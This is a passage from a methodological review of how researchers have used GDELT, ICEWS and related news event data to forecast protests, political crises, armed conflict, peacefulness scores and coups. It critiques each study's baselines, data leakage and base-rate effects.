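Two later failures show how much EMBERS depended on reading dates. In early 2015 the team installed new software for interpreting phrases such as "in fourteen days". The software did not support Portuguese, so the team translated its Spanish rules, but the translated rules did not work well enough. EMBERS then failed to forecast the size of Brazil's huge protests in March. In Mexico, it predicted a nationwide protest for 1 December 2014 but not the protests in individual cities, partly because it did not recognise "#1Dmx" as a date.

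### GDELT as the target

Congyu Wu and Matthew Gerber combined GDELT and Twitter data to forecast unrest during the Arab Spring, according to the GDELT Project's *Forecasting Civil Unrest Using Social Media and Protest Participation Theory*. Their inputs came from Twitter, and GDELT presumably supplied the data on the protests in Egypt that they were forecasting.

*Increasing Lead Time and Granularity of Civil Unrest Prediction* (Meng and Srihari, 2019) summarises what is probably the main result, that protests were more likely to begin when more social media posts described future protests. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti appear to describe the same study, though they credit it to another paper about Egyptian Twitter. They report that the general volume of political posts had no significant effect. This agrees with EMBERS's experience that announcements are more useful than general political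 posts.

If GDELT was the target, the result doesn't show whether its records would improve a forecast made from tweets. It may also overstate how well tweets predict protests. Wang and colleagues checked articles behind GDELT's protest records and found that some were about planned protests. If activists announce a march on Twitter and newspapers report the announcement, GDELT may record a protest even if the march never takes place, and a forecast made from the tweets would be counted as correct.

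Meng and Srihari entered IARPA's Mercury Challenge, a competition to forecast the number of events per day in the Middle East. Their own model was a neural network that used tweets and economic indicators but not GDELT. Each forecast scored between 0 and 1 by how close it was to the true count. The organisers' benchmark was ARIMA, a standard method that forecasts a series from its recent values and forecast errors.

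From November 2018 to early January 2019, the network averaged 0.83 in Egypt and ARIMA averaged 0.36. In Jordan both averaged 0.70. ARIMA was ahead in all five of the overlapping periods that began on 1 November, and behind in a separate period from August to October. The Egyptian result is less decisive than it looks, because the organisers fitted ARIMA only to data from before the competition. Refitting ARIMA as new events arrived would have made a fairer test of the tweets and economic data.

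### Roadblocks in Bolivia

Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti compared news text with a stronger time-series baseline in their study of Bolivian roadblocks. They used 386,884 articles (about 181 a day) from 2020 to 2026, all from one Bolivian news aggregator. They predicted whether social conflict disrupted any of six major routes on a given day.

A language model converted each headline into 384 numbers that represent its meaning. The researchers averaged these for each day, giving more weight to headlines that another model rated relevant to roadblocks. A program called Prophet estimated the weekly and annual cycles, and an XGBoost model produced the final probability.

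The main comparison model was SARIMA, a version of ARIMA with a weekly cycle. It used only the past record of roadblocks, and the researchers refitted it every day. The first row of the table gives the scores for forecasting a 41 per cent chance of roadblocks every day, which matches the actual share of days with roadblocks, and raising an alarm every day. A lower Brier score is better.

| Model | AUC, 1 day ahead | F1, 1 day | Brier score, 1 day | AUC, 7 days ahead | Brier score, 7 days |
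|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant forecast | 0.500 | 0.583 | 0.242 | 0.500 | 0.242 |
| Headlines only | 0.514 | 0.584 | 0.243 | 0.438 | 0.255 |
| Cycles only | 0.628 | 0.591 | 0.247 | 0.604 | 0.258 |
| Cycles and news | 0.677 | 0.617 | 0.220 | 0.578 | 0.239 |
| SARIMA | 0.704 | 0.638 | 0.223 | 0.606 | 0.252 |

One day ahead, SARIMA ranked the days better than the combined model did. At the thresholds the researchers chose, it also caught one more roadblock day and raised 58 fewer false alarms. The combined model's probabilities were more accurate, however. SARIMA's were often too extreme, and from three days ahead its Brier score was worse than that of a constant forecast. The combined model's score beat the constant forecast's at every lead time, but by only about 1 per cent at seven days.

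Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti write that SARIMA's advantage in ranking days reverses at longer lead times. It does reverse at four to six days ahead, but SARIMA is better again at seven. They also conclude that the past record of roadblocks is of little use without the news, because an XGBoost model that included the outcomes of recent days had an AUC of only 0.474 one day ahead, which is worse than guessing. But SARIMA reached 0.704 from the same history, so the XGBoost model probably had a fault.

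The F1 scores again come from thresholds that the researchers chose using the test days. The headlines-only model, for example, could barely distinguish days with roadblocks from days without, so its best threshold produced an alarm on 1,760 of the 1,761 days. Its F1 of 0.584 is almost exactly the score for predicting a roadblock every day.

GDELT was not among the inputs. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti argue that a global database cannot by itself deal with conflicts as local as Bolivia's, but they did not test this. They could do so by adding GDELT's daily counts of threats and protests in Bolivia to both SARIMA and the combined model, then repeating the forecasts. Any improvement over SARIMA would show that GDELT contains information missing from the history of roadblocks, and any improvement over the combined model would show that it contains information missing from the local headlines.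 Because the target comes from official road records, GDELT could not score well merely by predicting news coverage.

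## Forecasting domestic political crises and armed conflict

Political crises and wars last longer than most protests and are much rarer. Colombia, for example, had only three months of domestic political crisis between 2003 and 2013. With so few cases, a researcher can easily find patterns that fit those months perfectly by chance.

Keneshloo, Cadena and colleagues (2014) studied Colombia and four other Latin American countries in *Detecting and Forecasting Domestic Political Crises*. They defined a domestic political crisis as significant opposition to the government, usually after an election or an unpopular law. GDELT does not record which months were crises, so they took their labels from ICEWS, which does. This kept the labels separate from the GDELT inputs, although both datasets draw on similar news.

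### From a month of records to a graph

The researchers turned each month's records for a country into a graph. The nodes are actor roles, such as government or police, and each link carries the root code of an event between two of them. An invented month with five records gives five links:

| Record | Link |
|---|---|
| The opposition demands a minister's resignation | Opposition–10–government |
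| The government refuses | Government–12–opposition |
| Civilians demonstrate against the government | Civilians–14–government |
| Police arrest some of the demonstrators | Police–17–civilians |
| The government holds talks with trade unions | Government–04–unions |

The government is at the centre of this graph. Two links connect it to the opposition, one to the unions and one to civilians. The police are at the edge, linked only to civilians. The links have no direction, so "police–17–civilians" could also mean that civilians had detained police officers.

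Any part of a graph is a subgraph. "Government–14–civilians–17–police", for instance, represents a protest and a crackdown. The gSpan algorithm finds every subgraph that appears in at least a chosen share of the months, say 60 per cent. Keneshloo and colleagues ran it separately on the crisis months and the quiet months, then discarded the subgraphs that were frequent in both.

| Subgraph | Crisis months (of 5) | Quiet months (of 20) | Result |
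|---|---|---|---|
| Government–14–civilians–17–police | 4 | 3 | Kept as a sign of crisis |
| Government–06–business | 1 | 14 | Kept as a sign of quiet |
| Government–04–unions | 5 | 18 | Dropped: frequent in both |
| Opposition–12–government | 2 | 8 | Dropped: frequent in neither |

The rule depends only on which side of the threshold a subgraph falls. A subgraph that appeared in 3 of the 5 crisis months (60 per cent) and 11 of the 20 quiet ones (55 per cent) would also count as a sign of crisis, though the two rates are nearly the same.

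Keneshloo and colleagues set the threshold so that 500 to 1,000 subgraphs remained. They represented each month as a list of ones and zeros showing which subgraphs it contained, and trained two standard classifiers to separate crisis months from quiet ones. This is detection rather than forecasting, because the events come from the same month as the crisis.

### Perfect detection from three months

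| Country | Crisis months (of 132) | AUC, LogitBoost | AUC, support vector machine | MCC, LogitBoost | MCC, support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Brazil | 6 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Mexico | 10 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Venezuela | 36 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Argentina | 76 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.33 |

AUC was almost perfect in the countries with the fewest crises and poor in those with the most. Chance patterns would produce this result, because it is easier to find something common to three months than to 76. If the subgraphs were real signs of crisis, more examples should have made them easier to find.

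There are so many possible subgraphs that such coincidences are almost certain. With 32 roles and 20 event types, there are 9,920 possible links between two different roles and about six million ways to connect two links. A subgraph that is unrelated to crises and appears at random in 20 per cent of months has a 0.8 per cent chance of appearing in all three of Colombia's crisis months. About 800 of every 100,000 such subgraphs would do so, enough to fill the whole feature set.

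These coincidences would not help a classifier recognise a crisis month that was left out of the search. But Keneshloo and colleagues do not say whether they set the test months aside before mining the subgraphs. If they mined all 132 months first, they chose features that already fit the test months. They could check for this by labelling three random quiet months as crises and repeating the whole procedure. If detection was still perfect, the original result would not be evidence that the method can detect real crises.

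The subgraphs are also less convincing than they look. The most prominent one for Colombia shows conflict between rebels, the military and the government, which the researchers link to the country's guerrilla war. But that war continued throughout the period, so it cannot explain why three particular months stood out.

For Argentina, either LogitBoost's MCC of 0.63 or its AUC of 0.60 may be wrong. If the classifier raised about as many alarms as there were crises, that MCC implies a balanced accuracy of about 81 per cent, which is very hard to reconcile with the AUC.

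The only comparison model used the same method without the event types. Its AUC in Mexico was 0.80, so knowing which actors interacted was nearly as useful as also knowing what they did. This model ran out of memory for Brazil and Colombia. The researchers did not test whether plain event counts would detect the crises equally well.

### Forecasting the next month

Keneshloo and colleagues used three logistic regressions to forecast whether the next month would be a crisis, with Lasso to remove weak inputs. One input to all three is whether the current month is a crisis, and none of them uses the mined subgraphs.

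| Model | Other inputs |
|---|---|
| Event counts | Number of events, mean tone and mean Goldstein score for each root code |
| Graph | Each actor's centrality, plus the size and shape of the whole graph |
| Hybrid | Both sets |

The three measures of centrality here are how many links an actor has, how few steps separate it from the other actors, and how often it lies on the shortest path between two of them. In the invented graph above, the government ranks highest on all three.

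The hybrid model did best in the three countries with enough crises to test. Its accuracy was 0.92 in Argentina and 0.95 in Venezuela, with a precision of about 0.89 in both. Argentina's test covered 42 months, 18 of them with crises. The scores are consistent with 17 hits, one miss and two false alarms, if the researchers rounded down. Venezuela's test had 10 crisis months. If it covered the 62 months not used for training, the scores are consistent with eight hits, two misses and one false alarm.

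Three errors in each country is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it seems, because crises tend to last for several months. A persistence forecast, which predicts that each month will match the previous one, makes only two errors for each unbroken run of crisis months, one when the run starts and one when it ends. Keneshloo and colleagues show no persistence baseline and do not list the crisis months, but the accuracy of a persistence forecast can be calculated from the number of runs.

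| Forecast | Argentina | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|
| Always "no crisis" | 57% | 84% |
| Persistence, if the crises formed one run | 95% | 97% |
| Hybrid model | 92% | 95% |
| Persistence, if they formed two runs | 90% | 94% |
| Persistence, if they formed three runs | 86% | 90% |

The hybrid model was therefore worse than persistence if the crises came in one run, and barely better if they came in two. Most of its accuracy could also come from the current month's crisis status, which is one of its inputs. A fourth regression with only that input would have shown whether GDELT added anything. Without that comparison, the study provides no evidence that GDELT improves on the record of past crises, and it did not test structural data.

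Mexico's result is weaker still. The researchers tried test periods of 20, 10 and 6 months, and scores rose as the period got shorter. In the 6-month test, from July to December 2013, the model correctly forecast three quiet months followed by three crisis months. If June was also quiet, predicting that each month would match the one before would have been right for five of the six months, missing only October.

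Because crises were rare, Lasso gave too much weight to quiet months, so Keneshloo and colleagues trained it mainly on crisis months and the months just before and after them. A model trained this way will overestimate the chance of a crisis in ordinary times unless someone corrects its probabilities. The researchers also shortened Venezuela's training period to balance the number of crises between the training and test periods, which a forecaster cannot do without knowing when crises will occur.

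The number of crises is uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. Argentina's training and test periods together cover all 132 months and contain 62 crisis months, but the paper's total for the same months is 76. Venezuela's two periods contain 21 crises, compared with a total of 36, but the researchers may have left some months out of those periods.

### Instability defined by protest counts

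In *Predicting Country Instability Using Bayesian Deep Learning and Random Forest*, Zebrowski and Afli (2024) labelled periods as unrest when GDELT's protest records rose far enough above their 90-day average, rather than using an outside list of crises. Their rule is much like that of Qiao and colleagues, but it can't be applied exactly as printed because it takes the square root of a negative number.

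The study's best model, a random forest, was 85 per cent accurate on current data and 75 per cent accurate when forecasting ahead. To get the higher figure, the model only had to reproduce the labelling rule, because the inputs and labels came from the same protest counts.

Zebrowski and Afli compare the random forest with other classifiers in Pakistan, Egypt and Sudan, but not with a simple rule, and they do not report how common unrest was. If unrest occurred in about 12 per cent of periods, as in Qiao and colleagues' data, always predicting "no unrest" would be about 88 per cent accurate and would beat the model on both tests.

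The description of the study also has serious inconsistencies. The test data supposedly came from 2019 alone, but for Pakistan they covered 778 days, or 35 per cent of the 2,222 days in the dataset. The test therefore probably ran into 2020 and 2021, which the researchers meant to exclude because of the pandemic. The title mentions Bayesian deep learning, but the researchers report no results for it. In their conclusion, they credit the good forecasts to an LSTM network and describe financial indicators, neither of which appears in the experiments.

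The same model appears in *Details of the big data used in predicting country instability* (Afli, Zebrowski and colleagues, 2022), a report for an EU-funded project that was building a migration forecasting tool. Afli and colleagues warn about duplicate records and found that a tenth of the web domains in their collection supplied more than 80 per cent of the events, but the labels still rely on raw counts. Both documents propose adding data from the World Bank and from Correlates of War, a long-running collection of data on wars, but neither reports a comparison of forecasts with and without them. The documents therefore do not show whether GDELT improves on past conflict or structural data.

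### Violence in Afghan districts

Yonamine (2013), in *A nuanced study of political conflict*, forecast the number of material-conflict records GDELT would have for each Afghan district in the following month. Libel (2022), in *Lesson (un)replicated*, describes the design and repeats it with ICEWS data.

The forecasts used only each district's past counts, in a model called ARFIMA (autoregressive fractionally integrated moving average). Its main feature is a long memory, controlled by a number *d* between 0 and 1. With no other terms, the model forecasts the long-run average if *d* is 0 and a repeat of this month's count if *d* is 1. If *d* is 0.4, it gives this month a weight of 0.40, last month 0.12 and the month before that 0.064, with smaller weights going back years.

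Yonamine trained the model on data from February 2001, made a forecast for May 2008, added that month to the training data and repeated this until April 2012. This is a realistic test because each forecast used only earlier months. The baseline was persistence. The table compares the two studies by the number of months in which ARFIMA had the smaller average error and by how much it reduced the error overall.

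| Area | Yonamine, GDELT: months won (of 48) | Error reduction | Libel, ICEWS: months won (of 48) | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District | 47 | 16.3% | 43 | 14.9% |
| Province | 40 | 12.8% | 42 | 19.6% |
| Whole country | 30 | 1.1% | 25 | 9.4% |

*Jay Yonamine's Forecasting Future Violence in Afghanistan*, from the GDELT Project, presents this work as showing how GDELT's fine spatial detail can improve forecasts. The district forecasts clearly improve on persistence, but simple averaging could explain the gain. If a district's count varies randomly around a steady level, this month's count is a poor forecast because it includes this month's random variation. Forecasting the average instead reduces the typical error by about 29 per cent. Adding districts together cancels much of the random variation, so there is less to gain from averaging at the national level, where 30 wins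 out of 48 could easily be luck. A comparison with the average of the past six or twelve months would show whether ARFIMA does more than smooth the data.

The counts are also a doubtful measure of violence. The New Republic reported that a map of GDELT data by Yonamine and two colleagues showed more than a million material conflicts in Afghanistan since 1979, 92 per cent of them after the American invasion began in October 2001. ICEWS has only 120,299 records of material conflict there from January 1995 to August 2021. Libel suggests that duplicates in GDELT explain the difference in scale, and that a lack of media interest partly explains the low ICEWS counts before the invasion.

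Libel found no publicly available source other than news-based event data to check the forecasts against. Yonamine's study therefore shows that GDELT's past counts help forecast its future counts, but not that they would improve a forecast made from military incident reports or other records of past violence. The study also included no structural data.

### The European Commission's conflict alarm

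The European Commission already had a conflict risk model, the Global Conflict Risk Index, based on structural data. In *Conflict Event Modelling*, Halkia, Ferri and colleagues (2020) tested whether event data could complement it with monthly warnings. They wanted to forecast what share of a country's events in the following month would be material conflict.

They trained a separate LSTM for each of 191 countries, using the monthly shares of the 20 root codes and the four QuadClass groups as inputs. Each network had about 15,000 weights but only about 180 months of GDELT data for training, so it could easily fit the noise.

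The split between training and test data makes this hard to detect. Halkia and colleagues randomly assigned half of the months to each set, so three-quarters of the test months had at least one neighbouring month in the training data. The model's forecasts for 2010 could therefore draw on training data from 2011, which a forecaster in 2010 would not have had.

| Country | Typical error with GDELT (percentage points) | Typical error with ICEWS (percentage points) |
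|---|---|---|
| Libya | 8.9 | 21.5 |
| Sudan | 4.1 | 9.7 |
| Egypt | 5.9 | 11.9 |
| Maldives | 7.1 | 21.0 |
| Nicaragua | 6.3 | 14.7 |

Halkia and colleagues conclude that GDELT gives more accurate forecasts than ICEWS, perhaps because ICEWS starts only in 1995. But each model forecast the shares in its own dataset, and GDELT's shares are probably steadier because it has far more records. If 20 per cent of events are material conflict, chance alone will move the monthly share by about 4 percentage points in a country with 100 records, and by about 0.4 points in one with 10,000. Comparing each model with a persistence forecast for the same dataset would show which improved more on that baseline, but the researchers do not report one.

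They also built an alarm that goes off when the forecast share is abnormally high compared with the previous three or six months. They tested it on five upheavals, using both datasets as well as a version of GDELT that kept only events with more than 100 mentions.

| Upheaval | GDELT | GDELT, over 100 mentions | ICEWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, February 2011 | Alarm | Alarm | None |
| Egypt, January 2011 | None | Alarm | None |
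| Sudan, December 2018 | None | Alarm | None |
| Maldives, February 2018 | None | None | None |
| Nicaragua, April 2018 | None | None | Alarm |

Three hits out of five mean little without the number of false alarms, which Halkia and colleagues do not report. A system that raised an alarm in a quarter of all months would catch at least three of five upheavals by chance about 10 per cent of the time. Each of the five months also had a 50 per cent chance of being in the training data.

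The 100-mention filter creates a further problem for Egypt and Libya. Both upheavals fall in GDELT's historical files, where mention counts include later coverage, so some events may have passed the threshold only after the forecast date. Sudan's upheaval came after GDELT had moved to its live feed, so it is better evidence for the filter.

Halkia and colleagues blame the failures in Nicaragua and the Maldives on a lack of news. That explanation doesn't fit Nicaragua very well, because ICEWS raised an alarm there with far fewer records. Halkia and colleagues started the GDELT series in the same period as the structural index to compare the two models, but they report no comparison. The study therefore does not show whether GDELT would improve the Commission's existing forecasts.

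### Estimating how peaceful a country is

The Global Peace Index gives 163 countries a yearly score from 1 (most peaceful) to 5. It combines 23 indicators, such as violent crime and arms imports, and many of the indicators are slow and expensive to collect. *Understanding peacefulness through the world news* (Voukelatou, Miliou and colleagues, 2021) used GDELT to estimate the score each month, from one to six months ahead.

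Since the index has no monthly scores, they drew a straight line between each March score and the next, which turned 13 yearly values into 145 monthly ones. For each country, they trained six kinds of model on the monthly number of events in each GDELT category, using the most recent 72 months each time. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, did best overall.

| Country | Correlation, 1 month ahead | Average error, 1 month | Correlation, 6 months ahead | Average error, 6 months |
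|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.88 | 0.6% | 0.85 | 1.0% |
| United States | 0.88 | 1.2% | 0.71 | 1.9% |
| Pakistan | 0.85 | 0.7% | 0.64 | 1.0% |
| Yemen | 0.83 | 5.1% | 0.66 | 8.0% |

These were among the best results. In Cyprus, Estonia, Moldova, Mongolia and Romania, the estimates tended to move in the opposite direction to the scores. Yemen's average one-month error fell to 2.6 per cent when the researchers trained on only 36 months of data, so that data from before the civil war dropped out sooner.

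The errors are small mainly because the scores change so little. In the year after the Brussels bombings of March 2016, Belgium's score rose from 1.47 to 1.536. If the rise was steady, the score changed by 0.0055 a month, and a forecast that repeated the previous month's value would have had an error of less than 0.4 per cent. The American model's one-month error was 1.2 per cent, or about 0.03 points. For repeating the previous month's value to produce an error that large, the American score would have had to move by about a third of a point in a year, roughly five times as much as Belgium's.

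Voukelatou and colleagues ruled out models that use past scores because the straight lines would make the task too easy. The lines do make it easy, so a low error on these targets is not evidence of skill. A fair baseline would repeat the last published yearly score, which a user would have without GDELT. The study does not report this baseline, so it does not show that GDELT improves on the index's own history or the structural data behind it.

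The straight lines also contain information from the future. The value for September 2016 depends on the score for March 2017, so nobody could have used it to train a model in October 2016. This can make the monthly values misleading. In Chile, mass protests began in October 2019, but the line starts to rise in March 2019 because it leads to the higher score of March 2020.

The researchers argue that where a model and the official score disagree, the model may be right. In Colombia, for example, the estimate fell in September 2016, when the government signed a peace accord with the FARC rebels, while the interpolated score was still rising. This is plausible, but they illustrate it with a few important dates that they chose themselves. To test it properly, they would have to list the events first and then count how often the estimates moved in the right direction.

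Some of the models' associations are hard to believe. When the journalist Jamal Khashoggi was murdered in October 2018, the estimate for Saudi Arabia moved towards peace, because news about the case increased records of economic cooperation and appeals for aid. In June 2020, after the police killing of George Floyd, records of riots moved the US estimate towards peace. Voukelatou and colleagues suggest that this is because protest helps to improve American society. A simpler explanation is that riot records and the index happened to move in opposite directions during the six training years, which contained only a handful of independent yearly scores.

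### Adding GDELT to existing conflict data

Attinà and colleagues tested GDELT's value most directly. They entered a competition run by ViEWS, a project that forecasts political violence, to predict changes in the number of deaths from armed conflict in African countries two to seven months ahead. The target was the change in the logarithm of one plus the monthly deaths recorded by UCDP. Using the logarithm keeps a few very deadly months from dominating the results.

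The competition already supplied 653 variables, including 48 on past violence from UCDP and eight from ACLED, as well as hundreds of structural indicators on subjects such as health, poverty and political institutions. Attinà and colleagues added 100 series from GDELT by measuring each of the 20 root codes in five ways. They used only events from the lead paragraphs of articles.

With 753 variables and at most about 30 years of monthly data, they needed a method that would discard most of the inputs. They fitted an elastic net separately for each country. This is a regression that minimises:

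squared error + λ × (½ × sum of absolute weights + ¼ × sum of squared weights)

The first part of the penalty is the same as Lasso's. The second shrinks large weights and tends to spread weight across similar inputs instead of keeping only one. The researchers then removed all the GDELT series and repeated the forecasts for January 2017 to December 2019.

The forecasts were slightly more accurate without GDELT at all six lead times and on all three measures of error. For forecasts seven months ahead, removing GDELT lowered the average squared error across the 35 countries from 1.50 to 1.48, about 1.5 per cent.

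| Effect of removing GDELT, seven months ahead | Countries | Largest changes in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts improved | 13 | Libya (−0.243), Mozambique (−0.242), Mali (−0.228) |
| No change | 18 | |
| Forecasts got worse | 4 | Niger (+0.142), Burkina Faso (+0.113), Democratic Republic of Congo (+0.071) |

The gains in Niger and Burkina Faso could be real, since GDELT may pick up signs of violence there that the other sources miss. But neighbouring Mali had a larger loss, so the results do not suggest a consistent regional advantage. When a researcher adds 100 noisy series to hundreds of others, some will match past deaths by chance, and the elastic net will keep them even though they do not help predict deaths in later months.

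Attinà and colleagues consider the small loss acceptable because GDELT makes the forecasts easier to interpret. In Rwanda, for instance, their model relied for several years on a single GDELT series about contentious events, which they read as a sign that political factors drove the conflict. However, removing GDELT did not change the error in Rwanda, so the model's reliance on that series is weak evidence of what caused the violence.

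Their model ranked fourth on squared error in the test period but seventh when the organisers scored real forecasts for October 2020 to March 2021. The comparison of the model with and without GDELT covers only the test period. It also uses the flawed weights for GDELT's event classes, though these affect only 40 of the 100 series.

The test did not measure GDELT's main advantage, speed. For each forecast, it cut off every source at the same month, even though GDELT data are available within a day and many structural indicators take a year or more. In the real forecasts, the competition's data ended in August 2020 and the first target month was October. A forecaster could have added GDELT's records for most of September, when the other sources had nothing new. To find out whether that helps, researchers would need to repeat the comparison using only the data available from each source on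 the day of the forecast.

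## Forecasting coups

Coups are even rarer than political crises. A widely used list by the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne has 414 attempts from 1960 to 2016, according to Predictive Heuristics' *Taking stock of the risk of coups d'etat in 2017*. That averages about seven a year, but the number fell over time and was usually between two and four in the last 15 years of that period.

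Powell and Thyne define a coup attempt as any illegal and open move by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the head of the executive. Powell treats an attempt as successful if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days. On 29 August 2026, soldiers clashed for several hours with forces loyal to Niger's military government. *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (allAfrica, 2026) calls this an apparent attempt to seize power. An event like this belongs in a dataset of coup attempts but not in one of changes of leader, because the government survived. Some forecasters predict coup attempts and others predict changes of leader, so their scores are not directly comparable.

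### What a 0.25 per cent base rate does to a warning

The world had 195 countries in 2016, which makes 2,340 country-months a year. Three coup attempts a year give a monthly base rate of 0.13 per cent, and seven give 0.30 per cent. A rate of 0.25 per cent, or about six attempts a year, is rather high for the years just before 2016.

Suppose a model catches 80 per cent of coup attempts and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of months without one. Its balanced accuracy is 87.5 per cent, higher than Qiao and colleagues' protest models achieved in any of their five countries. In 10,000 country-months at a base rate of 0.25 per cent, the model would catch 20 of the 25 attempts and raise 499 false alarms, so only about 4 per cent of its warnings would be right. At three attempts a year, that share would fall to 2 per cent.

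A government that used this model would get false warnings for about ten countries every month. For half of the warnings to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

Coups are easier to forecast over a longer window. Six attempts a year amount to about 3 per cent of country-years, so a yearly model with the same 80 per cent detection rate and 5 per cent false-alarm rate would be right in about a third of its warnings. But those warnings would not show when in the year to expect the coup.

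The base rate of coups also changes. According to Axios' *Coups are making a comeback*, there were at most two successful coups a year from 2015 to 2020, then five in 2021, the most since 1999. A model trained on the quiet years would have underestimated the probabilities for 2021, even if it had ranked the right countries highest. AUC depends only on the ranking, so it would not reveal the error.

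### An early-warning system without a test

Very few researchers have used GDELT to forecast coups. *Predicting coups in real time* (Masunda, 2025) proposes a system for the African Union in which a random forest would combine political, economic, social, security and regional indicators. GDELT would supply the data on protests, and other inputs would come from sources such as the World Bank, election monitors, defence budgets and military intelligence reports.

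Masunda reports no results from a trained model. The accuracy figures in the paper come from other studies, and Masunda does not present any of them as a score for forecasting coups. One is 96.06 per cent for a random forest in "early warning systems". That would be a poor result for monthly coup forecasts, since always predicting "no coup" is more than 99 per cent accurate. Drawing on earlier research, Masunda describes bad governance, political exclusion, economic grievances and military discontent as the most predictive factors.

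The main example is the coup of September 2021 in Guinea, in which Colonel Mamady Doumbouya overthrew President Alpha Condé. Masunda argues that the model "would have" given a first warning three to six months ahead and a critical alert one to three months ahead. The evidence is a list of grievances:

- Condé had changed the constitution to win a third term in 2020.
- The government raised the price of bread from 1,500 to 2,000 Guinean francs in early 2021, which set off protests.
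- It announced a rise in the price of petrol a month before the coup.
- It cut the army's budget, and Doumbouya complained that his unit lacked resources.

Masunda's analysis is a reconstruction: he chose the indicators and rated their importance knowing that a coup had taken place. One regional indicator is even a consequence of the coup, namely that it would encourage soldiers in neighbouring countries to act against their own governments.

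A real test would freeze the model and its data at the end of August 2021, produce a probability for every African country, and count how many ranked above Guinea. The list of warning signs in Guinea cannot show how often the same signs appear without a coup. Many governments raise fuel prices, and the president of neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire also won a disputed third term in 2020, but no coup followed there.

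### Crystal Cube

Crystal Cube, a system published in 2021, produced forecasts from GDELT and scored them. It predicted irregular leadership changes, in which a leader loses or gains power outside the normal rules. The developers graded each change by severity.

| Level | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Customary | King Salman succeeds King Abdullah in Saudi Arabia, 2015 |
| 0.2 | Dissent | David Cameron resigns after the Brexit vote, 2016 |
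| 0.4 | Demonstration | Richard Nixon resigns over Watergate |
| 0.6 | Duress | Hosni Mubarak resigns amid mass protests in Egypt |
| 0.8 | Disintegration | A disputed election leads to violent clashes in Madagascar, 2002 |
| 1.0 | Catastrophic | The army ousts Robert Mugabe in Zimbabwe, 2017 |

Coups appear only at the top level, but the published test checks only whether an irregular change occurred, so Cameron's resignation counts the same as Mugabe's overthrow.

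The system takes the daily number of articles about each CAMEO event type in each country and divides it by the worldwide number for that type, to correct for growth in the volume of news. This makes each country's input depend on events elsewhere. If 40 of the world's 1,000 articles about troop movements concern Thailand, its share is 4 per cent. If a war on another continent adds 3,000 such articles, Thailand's share falls to 1 per cent, even though its army's behaviour has not changed.

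Neural networks then compress a year of data from 263 GDELT series into 60 numbers, and 1,591 World Bank indicators into 30. An LSTM uses the compressed data and the original GDELT series to forecast the next month. The developers trained it on data from 1999 to 2011 and tested it on data from 2012 to 2020.

| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Country-months (167 countries) | 26,052 | 18,036 |
| Irregular leadership changes | 117 | 94 |
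| Base rate | 0.45% | 0.52% |

The LSTM had an AUC of 0.774 in the test, compared with 0.699 for a random forest. The two methods had similar AUCs when forecasts also counted as correct if the change happened up to 11 months later. The developers set the alarm threshold to give false alarms in 2 per cent of the quiet training months. The same rate in the test would mean about 359 false alarms. If the system caught half of the 94 changes, about 12 per cent of its warnings would be correct. Catching all 94 would raise this to only 21 per cent.

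These figures are weak evidence of how well Crystal Cube forecasts coups. Predictive Heuristics' *How are coups measured?* lists only ten country-years with a successful coup from 2010 to 2019, so probably only about a tenth of Crystal Cube's 94 targets were coups. The system could have missed all of them and still had a respectable AUC.

Of the five countries the model ranked highest for July 2015, three had an irregular change within a year: Greece, Australia and Macedonia. None of these was a coup. In Australia, for instance, Prime Minister Tony Abbott lost a vote in his own party. The list for March 2019 included Sudan, where the army removed Omar al-Bashir on 11 April after months of protest. The alarm for Sudan seems to have lasted from March to October, so it was a better guide to which country was in crisis than to the month of the change. (The developers date this alarm to 2016,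 presumably by mistake.) They also mention riots in France and a corruption indictment in Israel as significant events in countries where the forecast change did not happen, but if such events count, almost any warning about a troubled country would be confirmed.

It is also unclear how much GDELT contributed, because the developers did not run the LSTM without it. Their simple baseline issues random warnings at each country's historical rate, which is much weaker than ranking the countries by that rate.

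### Leadership changes forecast from ICEWS

Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014) used ICEWS for a similar task in *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*. Their stricter definition gave 45 changes in about 26,000 country-months from March 2001 to March 2014, a base rate of 0.17 per cent. Sixteen of these coincided with coups on Powell and Thyne's list, and most of the others followed mass protests or armed revolts. Failed coup attempts, which did not count as changes of leader, occurred in 16 country-months over the same period.

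Their method, split-population duration regression, separates the question of which countries are vulnerable from the question of when a change will come:

monthly risk = chance that the country is vulnerable × monthly chance of a change if it is

For example, if a country has a 60 per cent chance of being vulnerable, and vulnerable countries at that stage have a 2 per cent chance of a change each month, its monthly risk is 1.2 per cent. A stable democracy with a 0.1 per cent chance of being vulnerable has a risk of 0.002 per cent. Slow-changing data such as national income mostly determine the chance that a country is vulnerable. Monthly counts of ICEWS events, such as protests against the government, help estimate the chance of a change in vulnerable countries.

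Beger and colleagues built seven such models around different themes and combined them, weighting each by how well it had forecast the period from January 2010 to April 2012. They then tested the models on the following 23 months.

| Model | Main inputs for timing | AUC in test |
|---|---|---|
| Public discontent | Protests, and verbal conflict between government and dissidents | 0.820 |
| Contagion | Resistance and repression in nearby countries | 0.814 |
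| Financial | Inflation and currency reserves | 0.787 |
| Leader characteristics | Time in power, cooperation within the government | 0.776 |
| Protest | Protests and low-intensity conflict | 0.752 |
| Internal conflict | Protests, tension within the government, mobile phones | 0.743 |
| Global instability | Infant mortality, factionalism, insurgency in nearby countries | 0.726 |
| **All seven combined** | | **0.839** |

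The two best single models rely on event data for timing, but the financial model beat two other models that do the same. Even the financial model uses a count of resistance events to identify vulnerable countries, so the comparison is imperfect. The test also contained only eight changes of leader, which makes the standard error of an AUC near 0.8 about 0.09, so the differences between the models could easily be due to chance.

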